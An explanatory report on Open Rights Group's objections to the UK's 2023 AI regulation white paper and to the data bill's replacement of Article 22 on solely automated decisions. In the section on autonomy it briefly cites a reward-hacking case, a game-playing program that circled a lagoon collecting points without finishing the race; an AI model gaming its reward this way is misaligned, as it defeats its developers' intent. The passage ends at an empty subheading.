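# Open Rights Group's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

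## The white paper and what Open Rights Group said about it

In March 2023 the UK government proposed to regulate artificial intelligence through five principles without legal force, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. That month it also introduced a new version of a data protection bill in Parliament, which would loosen the legal limits on fully automated decisions about people. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, opposed both proposals in 2023, as it had opposed their forerunners in 2022.

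Much of the dispute is about the term "solely automated decision", which means a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. For example, a loan refusal is solely automated if the lender's software issues it and nobody looks at the case. The decision falls outside the definition if a loan officer weighs the software's score against other information and could decide differently, even if the score counted for a lot. The hard cases are those in which an official signs off whatever the system produces. At the time, the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit, restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

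Campaigners founded Open Rights Group (ORG) in 2005. In its 2022 submission to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper*, the group said it works to protect privacy and free speech online, and that it had local groups across the UK and over 20,000 active supporters. It also campaigns on state surveillance, encryption, online safety law and the Home Office's use of migrants' data. Mariano delli Santi was its legal and policy officer during the dispute.

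### The white paper's model

UK governments usually set out policy for comment in a white paper before acting. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023 and took comments until 21 June. Its proposals covered systems that are "adaptive", meaning they infer patterns from data that people often cannot easily discern, and "autonomous", meaning some can make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control. Earlier versions of all five principles for these systems had appeared in a July 2022 policy paper.

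| Principle in the 2023 white paper | What it asked for | Predecessor in the 2022 policy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Systems work securely and reliably throughout their life, and someone continually assesses and manages the risks | Two separate principles, one on safe use and one on technical security and reliable function |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Affected people can get enough information about a system to enforce their rights | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
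| Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | Fairness, in the sense that high-impact outcomes should be justifiable and not arbitrary |
| Accountability and governance | Effective oversight, with clear lines of accountability from design to use | Responsibility of identifiable legal persons for AI governance |
| Contestability and redress | Where appropriate, people can contest a harmful decision or outcome | Clear routes to redress or contestability |

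The government would issue the principles, and regulators would apply them using their existing powers. Each regulator would decide which principles mattered in its field, publish guidance on how to comply, and work with other regulators when a use of AI fell under more than one of them. The department gave the example of an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely chosen in the past. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance. The guidance could set out what information the firm should provide, what checks it should run on its supply chain, how it should look for bias and how it should let people contest a result.

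The principles were optional at first, and regulators had discretion over how they applied them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no plans to widen any regulator's remit, and acknowledged in a footnote that a regulator might face a legal challenge if it tried to enforce a principle beyond its existing powers. The department also said its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, even though redress was one of the five principles. A rejected job applicant could still rely on the Equality Act or data protection law, but would have no claim based on the principles.

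To hold the system together, the department planned a set of central functions inside government. There were seven:

- monitoring and evaluating the framework as a whole
- helping regulators to apply the principles consistently
- keeping a risk register for the whole economy
- supporting innovators, including through a "sandbox" in which firms get regulators' help in bringing new products to market
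- educating businesses and the public
- scanning for new developments
- keeping UK rules compatible with those of other countries

These functions would not replace the regulators' work or amount to a new AI regulator. The department thought a new regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing ones. It left open whether an independent body should take over the functions later.

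The government held one legal measure in reserve, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. It expected to introduce the duty after an initial period without it, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. The duty would have been light, because a regulator would have had to show that it had taken the principles into account but could still have concluded that its sector needed no action on a given principle. It would have applied only to regulators, and so would have affected companies using AI only through what their regulators chose to do.

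The department planned to respond to the consultation and issue the principles with initial guidance within six months. Over the following six months, it would encourage key regulators to publish their own guidance. A first evaluation report, due a year or more after publication, would consider whether the framework needed statutory backing. The consultation response was late. The department's *AI regulation* consultation page (2023) dates it to 6 February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper.

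### Why the government chose not to legislate

The department's main reason was the burden on business. It argued that new "rigid and onerous" legal requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. It was particularly worried about small firms, because they often lack the staff to comply with complicated rules while building products, and the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, made the same case in her foreword, warning against "rushing to legislate too early".

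A second consideration was the lack of evidence. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had just reviewed the regulation of digital technologies and concluded that regulating AI hastily risked stifling it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed and wanted stronger evidence before deciding on statutory measures. It also said it was premature to take specific regulatory action on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

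The government also relied on existing law. Equality law prohibits discriminatory outcomes whether a person or a machine produces them, data protection law requires fair processing, and product safety and consumer law cover some goods and services that contain AI. In the government's view, most of the legal protection already existed, but businesses lacked a clear account of how it fitted together. It also held that existing regulators knew their sectors and could judge risk by how AI was used. In the department's example, a chatbot that answers questions for a clothing shop does not need the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

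The department cited product safety law as a case where rules had encouraged better products, and it did not argue that regulation as such harms innovation. It treated public trust as necessary for the adoption of AI. It also admitted weaknesses in its plan, including gaps between regulators' remits, a shortage of technical expertise at many regulators, and uncertainty over whether consumer law would protect people who buy products that contain AI.

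These reasons are strongest against detailed rules for a technology that was changing by the month. They are weaker against the due-regard duty, which would have put no direct requirement on any business. The white paper also relied on existing rules about automated decisions while the government was asking Parliament to change them. In explaining the fairness principle, the department expected AI systems to comply with data protection law, "particularly around fair processing and solely automated decision-making". In a footnote to the same passage, it said that the No. 2 version of the data protection bill, then before Parliament, would reform that law.

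### What changed from the 2022 policy paper

The basic design was eight months old by then. DCMS, which held the AI brief before the new science department took it over, had published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) on 18 July 2022. The law firm Mayer Brown reported in *UK Government proposes a new approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) that existing regulators would interpret and implement six cross-sectoral principles, and that there was no current plan for new legislation. The 2022 paper set out to solve a problem that largely affected businesses. The law firm Cooley reported in *UK's new pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) that the government saw a lack of clarity about which laws applied, overlaps between regulators and inconsistency between sectors.

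DCMS asked for views over ten weeks, until 26 September 2022, and more than 130 organisations and individuals replied. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that most of them supported context-based regulation by existing regulators. But some feared that principles without statutory backing would be unenforceable, and some regulators worried that they lacked the legal basis even to consider the principles.

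The white paper answered these concerns in part. The department cut the six principles to five by merging safety with security, and it lengthened the definitions. The 2022 paper had proposed only a small layer of coordination, but the government now promised the central functions. It proposed the due-regard duty in response to doubts about enforcement. Some respondents had also asked for an explicit reference to human rights. The department declined to make human rights a principle, arguing that regulators must already follow existing law, but it mentioned the Human Rights Act in its explanation of fairness.

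The government kept its central choice to give the principles no legal force at the outset and have the same regulators apply them with the same powers. Open Rights Group's most detailed criticism predates the revisions. An objection from September 2022 to principles without legal force still applies to the 2023 text, but an objection to the wording of the fairness principle needs checking against the new definition. The group also could not have commented in 2022 on the due-regard duty, which the government had not yet proposed.

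### The group's documents, in order

Both strands of the dispute began on 18 July 2022, when DCMS published its policy paper and the government presented the first Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Open Rights Group replied to the paper and the bill separately but connected them from the start.

Open Rights Group's fullest statement on AI regulation is its 2022 response to the government's call for views. The cover is dated 30 September, four days after the call closed (Open Rights Group, 2022). The department did not name the 130 or so respondents in the white paper, so it is unclear whether it counted this one. In eight pages, the group answers three of the government's six questions, on the gaps in existing regulation, the reliance on sector regulators and the content of the principles. It also comments, unasked, on the ambition to be "world-leading". The group argues that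 regulators need a statutory footing and that the government was cutting back existing rights while offering only non-binding principles. It mentions the white paper several times, always as something still to come.

The group also wrote a shorter version for its website, *UK Government failing on AI regulation*. It discusses the 2022 policy paper, although the title could be taken to refer to the white paper. The page is undated, but its subject and its mention of a minister's recent remarks at the Conservative party conference place it in autumn 2022. On 19 October 2022, the group published a separate analysis of the data bill as presented in July.

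In the spring of 2023, Open Rights Group was focused on the bill's second version. Its publications page lists a briefing titled "Data Grab Bill will set back the UK economy and rights" under 12 April, two weeks after the white paper came out. The briefing refers to the bill's second reading on 17 April in the past tense, so the group must have revised it after the listed date. The group also submitted evidence on the bill that spring and, on 23 May, published a briefing on what the bill would mean for migrants. All of these documents address the proposed changes to data protection law, so they bear on the white paper only indirectly, through the safeguards that the white paper took for granted.

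Open Rights Group's closest thing to a direct comment on the 2023 proposals is a joint statement it signed, Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023). Public Law Project, a legal charity, coordinated the statement in June 2023. It opens with the charge that the white paper "misses a vital opportunity" to protect fundamental rights and democratic values, and it singles out the use of AI by public authorities. The New Law Journal (2023) reported on it on 14 June, a week before the consultation closed. In its own *AI white paper consultation response* (2023), Public Law Project said that 29 other individuals and organisations supported the text. Open Rights Group's signature shows that it endorsed the statement as a whole, but the wording is the coalition's, and the group might have put some points differently. Open Rights Group also gave the BBC a comment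 in June, which is evidence of its 2023 position but not a substitute for a consultation response.

A search of Open Rights Group's website and the government's published list of respondents found no separate submission from the group to the 2023 consultation. The group's publications page is the stronger evidence, because it includes replies to many other official consultations, such as the 2022 response and a November 2023 reply on surveillance powers, but nothing on the white paper.

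The government's list of respondents is much weaker evidence because it is incomplete. In its response to the consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the department reported 409 written replies, 232 through an online survey and 177 by email. It analysed the 359 that remained after removing duplicates, blanks and spam. It named only the 207 people and organisations that had used the survey and agreed to publication, so about 150 of the submissions it analysed are not publicly attributed.

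Open Rights Group is not among the 207 listed, but neither are several organisations that certainly wrote responses. Public Law Project is missing, as is the civil liberties organisation Liberty, which published its submission in full (Liberty, 2023). Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), from late June, mentions published responses from Connected by Data itself, Big Brother Watch, the Trades Union Congress and the West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee, and none of these four is on the list either. Open Rights Group may have emailed a response that it never published, or spoken at one of the department's 19 roundtables, whose participants the department did not name.

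## Objections to non-binding principles applied by existing regulators

On 30 September 2022, Open Rights Group responded to the government's July 2022 policy paper. It made four main objections to the government's model and two narrower complaints about how the government described AI. The white paper later changed some of the wording the group had criticised.

### Regulators' legal powers

Open Rights Group argued that regulators need a statutory basis to justify their actions or enforce the law. The government expected regulators to implement its principles but did not want to give them a statutory basis. The group concluded that the plan looked unworkable.

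Suppose a regulator tells a lender to let applicants contest its AI credit scores, and the lender refuses. The regulator can force the lender to comply only if the lender has broken a rule in data protection or financial services law.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had conceded part of this objection in the 2022 policy paper. It wrote that many regulators, "but not all", had enough flexibility in their powers to apply the principles. It also noted that the ICO can fine organisations that breach data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine those that breach equality law. The department was prepared to consider updating some regulators' powers, but saw no need for all regulators to have the same powers.

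The best reply to the group came from a regulator, the ICO. In *The Information Commissioner's response to DCMS's AI Regulation Policy Paper* (12 September 2022), the ICO pointed out that several of the principles were already legal obligations for anyone who develops or uses AI with personal data. Article 5 of the UK GDPR requires fairness and transparency, and Article 22 gave people ways to contest solely automated decisions. The ICO also expected the uses of AI that matter most for public policy to involve personal data. On that view, the principles were workable in much of the economy from the start, because the ICO could enforce the corresponding legal obligations.

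This shows that "unworkable" was too strong, but it does not fully answer the objection. Regulators can enforce a principle only as far as it repeats existing law, and a principle that only repeats the law adds little except coordination. The ICO was also unusually well placed, with a remit across the whole economy and the power to fine.

The white paper partly met the objection by holding in reserve a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The duty would have made clear that regulators were allowed to consider the principles, but it would not have given them new powers to investigate or punish. Five legal academics writing with the University of Bristol's Centre for Global Law and Innovation argued in *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (Charlesworth, Fotheringham, Gavaghan and colleagues, 2023) that such a minimal change in the law would not equip regulators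 to enforce the principles effectively. They called the principles "undeliverable", partly because the government had given so little detail on what they meant. Their submission is dated 19 June 2023, so unlike Open Rights Group they were judging the revised text.

The ICO and the Bristol academics disagreed about the model, but both wanted the government to analyse regulators' existing legal powers. In 2022 the ICO asked for a detailed analysis of the statutory provisions behind each principle, and of any important gaps or overlaps between regulators. Nine months later, Charlesworth and colleagues complained that the white paper still did not map regulators' remits and powers, and that this made it nearly impossible to judge whether the approach would work. The omission seriously weakens the government's case, which depended on existing law already providing most of the protection people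 needed.

### Gaps between sectors

Open Rights Group accepted that a general-purpose technology is difficult to regulate, but it objected to a purely sectoral approach. It cited privacy law in the United States, where it said separate laws for separate sectors had produced an incoherent patchwork that soon became obsolete and failed to protect personal data. The group wanted the government to define "contexts" and write rules broad enough to still apply when technology changes.

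A law written around the institutions that hold data when it passes can miss the companies that hold the data a decade later. Health data is a familiar example, though the group named no American statute. US federal health privacy rules apply to hospitals and insurers, but generally not to a fitness app that collects the same heart-rate readings.

The comparison only partly fits the UK, where the UK GDPR and the Equality Act already applied across sectors, and the AI principles were also cross-sectoral. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport admitted that a context-driven approach offers less uniformity than a centralised one, and presented the principles as the remedy. The ICO shared the group's worry about obsolescence but saw a greater danger in laws written for a particular technology, which could become outdated as quickly as the technology and create gaps of their own.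 It preferred technology-neutral law applied according to context. Open Rights Group's call for broad and flexible rules is compatible with that preference, and the main difference was over whether any new rules should be binding.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described one regulatory gap in the white paper. Road safety law works largely by licensing human drivers, which does not help when software is driving, and regulators could not solve this problem alone. For gaps in general, the department proposed that regulators and the new central functions would look for risks that nobody covered, and the government would then consider changing a regulator's remit or legislating. This is sensible for a product that has not reached the market, but less reassuring for a system already in use, because the people it affects carry the risk while officials study the gap.

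The central functions were the white paper's main improvement on this point. The Bristol academics still expected gaps, particularly in policing, and objected that the government had not explained where the central function would sit, how it would be funded or who would hold it to account. They also feared that a model dominated by government would erode regulators' independence. The ICO responded much more favourably in April 2023. According to Ropes & Gray's *UK Information Commissioner responds to Government's AI White Paper* (2023), it welcomed the central function but noted that regulators would be responsible for producing guidance. Another law firm, Akin Gump (2023), reports that the ICO also wanted the AI principles interpreted compatibly with data protection principles, so even a supportive regulator saw some risk that the new principles would make existing law less clear.

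### Whether firm rules help innovation

The government's case for voluntary principles assumed that binding rules could slow innovation. Open Rights Group called this a misconception and argued that such rules can help innovation. It said companies benefit from clear rules they can rely on when a new product raises difficult questions. It also argued that people accept a new technology only once they are confident that it does not threaten their rights, and that without this confidence companies can expect backlash and legal challenges.

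Open Rights Group and the government agreed on more than their language suggests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the white paper that the absence of cross-cutting AI regulation was creating uncertainty, which could undermine confidence and stifle innovation. It also called trust a critical driver of adoption. But it thought guidance from regulators could provide clarity without the burden of new legislation, and it reported that industry strongly supported starting that way. The group would have to reply that guidance without legal force provides less certainty, because a company cannot know whether its competitors will follow it or whether the next government will keep it.

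The disagreement over whether regulation would increase AI use and innovation is partly empirical, and Open Rights Group offered little evidence on it. The group cited a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, that found consistent public support for more and better regulation. Public support does not show that regulation would have either effect.

Open Rights Group made its most effective argument by quoting the government's own guidance on the growth duty against it. The duty requires regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. It took effect on 29 March 2017 under the Deregulation Act 2015 and covers most national regulators, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* page. The quoted passage warned that non-compliance harms legitimate businesses, because it disrupts competition and discourages them from investing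 in compliance. The department's revised guidance of 21 May 2024, *Growth Duty* (2024), keeps the passage and adds that having regard to growth does not mean having "less" regulation.

The quotation supports strict enforcement better than it supports new law, because it concerns companies that break existing rules, and a company that ignores a voluntary principle has not broken a rule. The group connected the quotation to the case for new law by arguing that weak rules favour offenders, since nobody can hold them to account. For example, a supplier that tests its recruitment software for bias has higher costs than a rival that skips the test, and a voluntary principle does not stop the rival from undercutting it. This is plausible, though the group did not try to show how often it happens.

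The growth duty also weakens the government's position, though the group did not mention this. It has much the same legal form as the due-regard duty that the white paper held in reserve. In 2023, most national regulators had a statutory duty to consider growth when they applied the AI principles, but no equivalent duty to consider the principles themselves. Equality and human rights law also bound them, so growth was not the only consideration with legal force. It is still hard to see why a duty to have regard to something was acceptable for growth but premature for fairness or redress.

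The ICO described its approach to enforcement as "light-touch", with guidance for well-intentioned organisations and penalties reserved for repeat offenders and bad actors. Open Rights Group had criticised the ICO's enforcement policy in an earlier consultation and repeated the criticism in its response to the white paper. It argued that a business-friendly regulator that leaves offenders unpunished exposes law-abiding companies to unfair competition.

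The group also warned that weak domestic standards could hurt British companies that sell abroad. Other governments were introducing binding rules or considering bans on some uses of AI, so a product built to meet British standards might be illegal in a foreign market. The group thought British companies could also suffer by association if the UK became known as a refuge for developers avoiding other countries' laws.

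Weak domestic rules do not prevent an exporter from building to a stricter foreign standard, and a company that sells only in the UK avoids the expense. The group's warning therefore applies mainly to companies that design for the home market and expand later, as many start-ups do. The ICO shared the concern and asked the government to minimise friction with the EU's AI Act so that companies could export products and import the data and infrastructure they needed. In the white paper, the government promised to work for compatibility with other countries' rules. Compatibility helps with paperwork and standards, but it could not make a product lawful in a country that had banned it. The group's point about reputation is more speculative, and the group gave no example to support it.

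### Fairness and the OECD principle

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said in 2022 that its AI principles built on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and demonstrated the UK's commitment to them. The OECD set out its principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it revised in 2024. Open Rights Group compared the wording and found the UK's version of fairness much narrower than the OECD's.

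| Text | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OECD principle 1.2, as the group quoted it in 2022 | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including dignity, autonomy, privacy, equality, social justice and labour rights |
| Fairness in the 2022 policy paper | High-impact outcomes, and the data behind them, should be justifiable and not arbitrary. Regulators decide what fairness means and where it is relevant |
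| Fairness in the 2023 white paper | AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Regulators should consider equality, human rights, data protection and consumer law |
| OECD principle 1.2 since May 2024 | Broadly the same values, with added text on misinformation and on risks from misuse |

The group was right about the 2022 text. A decision can be justifiable and non-arbitrary by the standards of the organisation that makes it and still violate someone's privacy or labour rights. None of the other five principles in the policy paper mentioned human rights or the rule of law, so they did not make up for the fairness principle being narrower than the OECD's, which was headed "Human-centred values and fairness" at the time. DCMS had also told regulators that fairness might not always be relevant in their sectors, which is hard to reconcile with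 the OECD's statement that its principles are complementary and "should be considered as a whole". The group cited that statement when it accused the government of cherry-picking.

The white paper revised the definition in a way that largely answers the group's 2022 criticism. The new wording covers legal rights and discrimination, and the explanation names the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. The OECD also directly states values such as dignity, autonomy and social justice, which count under the British version only so far as existing law protects them.

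Many respondents to the 2023 consultation still wanted human rights written into the principles. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused again, for the same reason as in the white paper, and also declined to add democracy or the rule of law. Three months later the OECD added all three to the heading of its principle 1.2, and it now treats fairness and privacy as parts of them. It apparently saw no serious conflict with the British approach, since its report to its Council that year listed the UK's cross-sectoral principles among those that "reflect the OECD AI Principles" (OECD, 2024).

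### Explainability and autonomy

The group also disputed two statements about the technology, but accepted that the government had drawn reasonable conclusions from them. One was DCMS's statement that the logic of AI systems cannot always be meaningfully explained. Open Rights Group replied that computers are deterministic, so their behaviour "can always be explained", even if this is difficult or expensive.

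This confuses reproducing a result with explaining it. With the same software, inputs and random settings, an engineer can usually rerun a model and record every calculation. But a rejected applicant cannot learn from a list of billions of multiplications why the model rejected her. Researchers are trying to turn such calculations into reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps by which one of its models reached its answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Money and effort may raise that share, but determinism does not guarantee it.

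Despite the technical mistake, the group raised a valid practical question when it asked who suffers if an organisation uses a system that it finds too expensive to explain. It suggested that the answer should affect whether anyone trusts the system. A company that manages its own stock with an opaque model bears any losses itself, but a landlord who screens tenants with one passes the risk to them. In its 2022 paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport included a strong safeguard for such cases, writing that regulators might prohibit unexplainable decisions entirely in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal. The white paper's version of the principle omits this safeguard and calls for explainability appropriate to the risk and to what current technology allows.

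Open Rights Group disputed a passage in which DCMS wrote that AI systems can decide how to pursue a goal in ways that nobody programmed or foresaw. It answered that automated systems rarely misbehave because of their autonomy, and that their behaviour instead reflects the negligence or intent of the people who trained and deployed them. This is a reasonable account of a credit-scoring model that discriminates because its developers used biased data, but a weaker account of systems that learn their own way to reach a goal. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game with points as its reward. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

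Nobody intended that behaviour, although the developers had chosen the reward that led to it. The group oversimplified the causes but was right to be concerned about responsibility. DCMS shared that concern in 2022, when it wrote that legal liability must always rest with an identifiable person or company. The white paper repeated the passage on autonomy almost word for word, but under its accountability principle it replaced the sentence on liability with a looser call for "clear lines of accountability".

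### The government's decision in February 2024

In its consultation on the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked whether the due-regard duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates while keeping the approach flexible. It received 409 written replies, and officials also heard from 364 people at roundtables and other meetings. The department reported that "most" respondents agreed somewhat or strongly in the main text of its response and "over half" in an annex, but it did not publish the exact share.

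Around a third of respondents wanted additional, targeted legal measures, and many suggested wider powers for regulators. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry out the duty. Others warned that introducing the duty too quickly could disrupt regulation, innovation and trust, and preferred a trial period without it, followed by a review. Respondents also gave some support to the group's older complaint about enforcement. Over half thought existing routes to redress for AI-related harms were inadequate, and those who doubted that the principles would cover the risks tended to mention the lack of statutory backing.

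The sample was self-selected and, as the department acknowledged, may not represent public opinion. But most replies came from a category that combined businesses, trade associations and trade unions, so the sample did not lean towards campaigners. Its support for the duty weakens the argument that a light legal obligation on regulators would have alarmed industry.

Ministers nevertheless decided not to introduce it yet. They argued that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was being developed, and promised to keep this under review. Their next decision would depend partly on plans they had asked 14 regulators to publish by 30 April 2024. The department also announced £10 million to improve regulators' expertise, and a review of gaps in their powers and remits. That review was close to what the ICO had requested in September 2022, and came after the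 government had designed the framework.

The department's response did move towards legislation in another area. The department accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with strengthening its initially light-touch approach as such models emerged. These requirements would do little about the systems used in lending, hiring and benefits decisions, which are often much simpler. For those, the department continued to rely on existing law and regulators' judgement.

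## Automated decisions and the data protection bill

Article 22 of the UK GDPR was the one existing rule written specifically for automation that covered decisions about lending, hiring and benefits. The data protection bill would have replaced it.

### Article 22 as it stood in 2023

Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefits has a legal effect. The usual examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are refusing an online loan and rejecting a job application. Recommending a film has neither kind of effect.

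An organisation could let software decide alone only if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law authorised it and laid down safeguards, or if the person had given explicit consent. Such decisions could use special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

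The exceptions came with a right to human review. An organisation that relied on a contract or on consent had to let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Data Protection Act 2018 required an organisation that relied on legal authorisation to notify the person, who then had a month to ask it to reconsider the decision or make a new one with human involvement.

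Open Rights Group overstated this protection in its May 2023 evidence to the committee examining the bill. It described rules that "prevent" companies and the government from making such decisions, and did not mention the exceptions. The limits of Article 22 were also unclear. HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) asked whether a decision happens when software produces a score or when somebody uses it, and what follows if a human decides after an algorithm has narrowed the options.

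### From removal to replacement

The proposal to remove Article 22 came in 2021 from the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, a group of three Conservative MPs whom the prime minister had asked for ideas on regulation after Brexit. According to HSF Kramer, the taskforce's fallback, if ministers found removal too radical, was to permit automated decisions and end human review of them.

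The government consulted on removal that September. The change would have made solely automated decisions lawful wherever an organisation had an ordinary legal ground for using the data and followed the rest of data protection law. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, quoted the consultation question in its submission and strongly disagreed. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, called the proposals a "step backwards" in her final speech in the post.

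The UK government dropped its proposal to remove Article 22 in *Data: a new direction*, its June 2022 response to the consultation, and acknowledged that the vast majority of respondents had opposed removal. But it planned to recast the article as "a right to specific safeguards" rather than "a general prohibition", the Law Gazette reported that day. The first version of the bill followed in July.

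In its 2022 response, Open Rights Group said the government had rightly noted the importance of Article 22 but then "diverged" from its own reply by restricting the article in the bill. It also said the government had promised to use the white paper to address requests, including one from the ICO, to extend Article 22 to decisions that are not solely automated.

The group's charge that ministers reversed their position is mostly wrong, because they had already announced the bill's main change in their reply. The group was right that ministers had given up on removing the restriction on automated decisions, and anyone who noticed only that concession could have expected the restriction to survive. A second article in the Law Gazette includes a description of human review as a key safeguard, but this was the respondents' view, which the government was summarising.

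The complaint about the white paper is stronger, because the government settled the legal change before publishing the policy that was supposed to inform it. In *Plans to reform the UK's data protection regime represent an important evolution*, techUK, the trade body for technology companies, read the reply as keeping Article 22 in some form and leaving its thresholds to the AI white paper. Ministers instead put new thresholds in the bill a month later, and the white paper created no rights over partly automated decisions. However, leaving the question to a white paper was not a promise to extend the law.

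### What the No. 2 bill would have changed

Clause 11 of the No. 2 bill would have deleted Article 22 and put four new articles, 22A to 22D, in its place.

| Issue | Article 22 in 2023 | No. 2 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by software alone, without special category data | Restricted, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent | Generally allowed on an ordinary legal ground, such as the organisation's legitimate interests |
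| The same decisions using special category data | Restricted more tightly | Still restricted, with similar exceptions |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give a view, and a right to contest | The same, plus information about decisions already taken |
| Meaning of "solely" automated | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement |
| Ministers' powers | Could add to the safeguards for decisions that the law authorised | Could specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and change the safeguards |

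Open Rights Group told the committee that the bill would expose people to automated decisions against their will unless the software used sensitive data. This was accurate but omitted the safeguards that remained. The group's earlier statement, in September 2022, that Article 22 would apply only to decisions using special category data was misleading for the same reason.

By November 2023, Open Rights Group had refined its argument in an updated briefing, *Data Bill Will Set Back UK Economy and Rights* (2023). The group accepted that people would keep a right to appeal, but argued that this right would be of little use because few people have the access or resources to scrutinise an AI system.

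To contest an automated decision, a person usually needs to see the data behind it. The bill would have let organisations refuse "vexatious or excessive" requests for data, which Open Rights Group considered a lower threshold for refusal than the existing "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The group also estimated that, with the bill's other changes to complaints, cases could routinely take 20 months or longer to resolve.

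The bill would also have let ministers take a type of decision outside the safeguards by declaring that it had meaningful human involvement or no significant effect. The group feared ministers would do this for arbitrary or political reasons. Alexandra Sinclair, writing in the Law Gazette, could not see why ministers needed a power to amend or remove safeguards through statutory instruments, which Parliament can reject but not normally amend. The powers could also have helped people, for example if a minister had ruled that signing off every result unread was not meaningful involvement, but the objection is that the bill left this choice to whoever held the office.

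### A dismissal under the two rules

Suppose a delivery company's software compares a courier's location records with her delivery times, classifies some of her deliveries as faked and closes her account. Nobody looks at the case, and the software uses no special category data.

Under Article 22, the company would have needed an exception. No statute authorises such a dismissal. Consent would be a weak basis, because the law requires people to give it freely and a courier who refuses may lose her work. The company would probably argue that the automated decision was necessary for its contract with her, and she could reply that a manager could have checked the records first. If the company lost that argument, the dismissal would have broken data protection law from the start, even if the company offered an appeal. If it won, it would still have had to give her a human review.

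Under the bill, the company would not have needed an exception. It could have relied on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, as long as her interests did not outweigh it. It would have had to tell her about the decision, let her respond and provide a human review on request. But she could no longer have argued that software should not have made the decision alone. A reviewer might have reinstated her after two weeks without income. If the software had also used her sickness record, the restriction on decisions made by software alone would still have applied.

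Employment law would not have helped everyone in her position. In 2023, only employees could bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal, usually after two years' service, and many couriers are not employees.

The April version of Open Rights Group's briefing *Data Bill Will Set Back UK Economy and Rights* (2023) mentioned unfair dismissals and disputed A-level grades. The group's *ADM joint letter* (2024), about the bill's successor, noted that Uber drivers in the Netherlands had used rights over automated decisions to challenge hiring and firing decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers in April 2023 under the EU's version of Article 22. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

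### How the bill bore on the white paper

The white paper's contestability principle depended on existing laws such as Article 22. BBC News covered both the white paper and the data protection bill on 13 June 2023 in *UK government must be more open on use of AI, say campaigners*. Mariano delli Santi of Open Rights Group told the BBC that the bill was "removing or watering down" existing safeguards and depriving regulators of the tools they need "when AI goes wrong". Shameem Ahmad, Public Law Project's chief executive, said in its *Government behind the curve on AI risks*, published with the joint statement that month, that the white paper and the bill together showed a failure to engage seriously with the risks.

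Delli Santi's description fits the general restriction, which the bill would have removed for most data. It fits the right to contest less well, because the bill kept that right, which would have given the contestability principle some legal backing. The ICO could no longer have objected to the courier's dismissal simply because software decided it, but it could still have enforced the rules on fairness, accuracy and human review.

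The government argued that the EU-derived rules, in force since 2018, were outdated and could hold back useful AI tools. It also presented the change as a clarification. The bill would have given organisations a statutory definition of a solely automated decision and a single list of safeguards. A lender would no longer have had to ask whether instant credit decisions were strictly necessary for its contracts. This would have simplified the rules, and Sinclair, a critic of the bill, accepted that a prohibition would not solve every problem.

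The need for clarity does not justify removing Article 22's restriction, because the government could have defined the terms and kept it. The bill also left the hardest question, how much human involvement counts as meaningful, largely to later regulations and guidance. The government can fairly say that safeguards remained, but the group showed that they would mostly have worked after the decision, when a person may already have lost a job or a loan. Judging whether the benefits outweighed this loss of protection would require evidence of how many useful systems Article 22 had blocked and how many people it had protected. Neither the group's submission to the committee nor the government's comments to the BBC included any.

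### When software shapes a decision that a person signs

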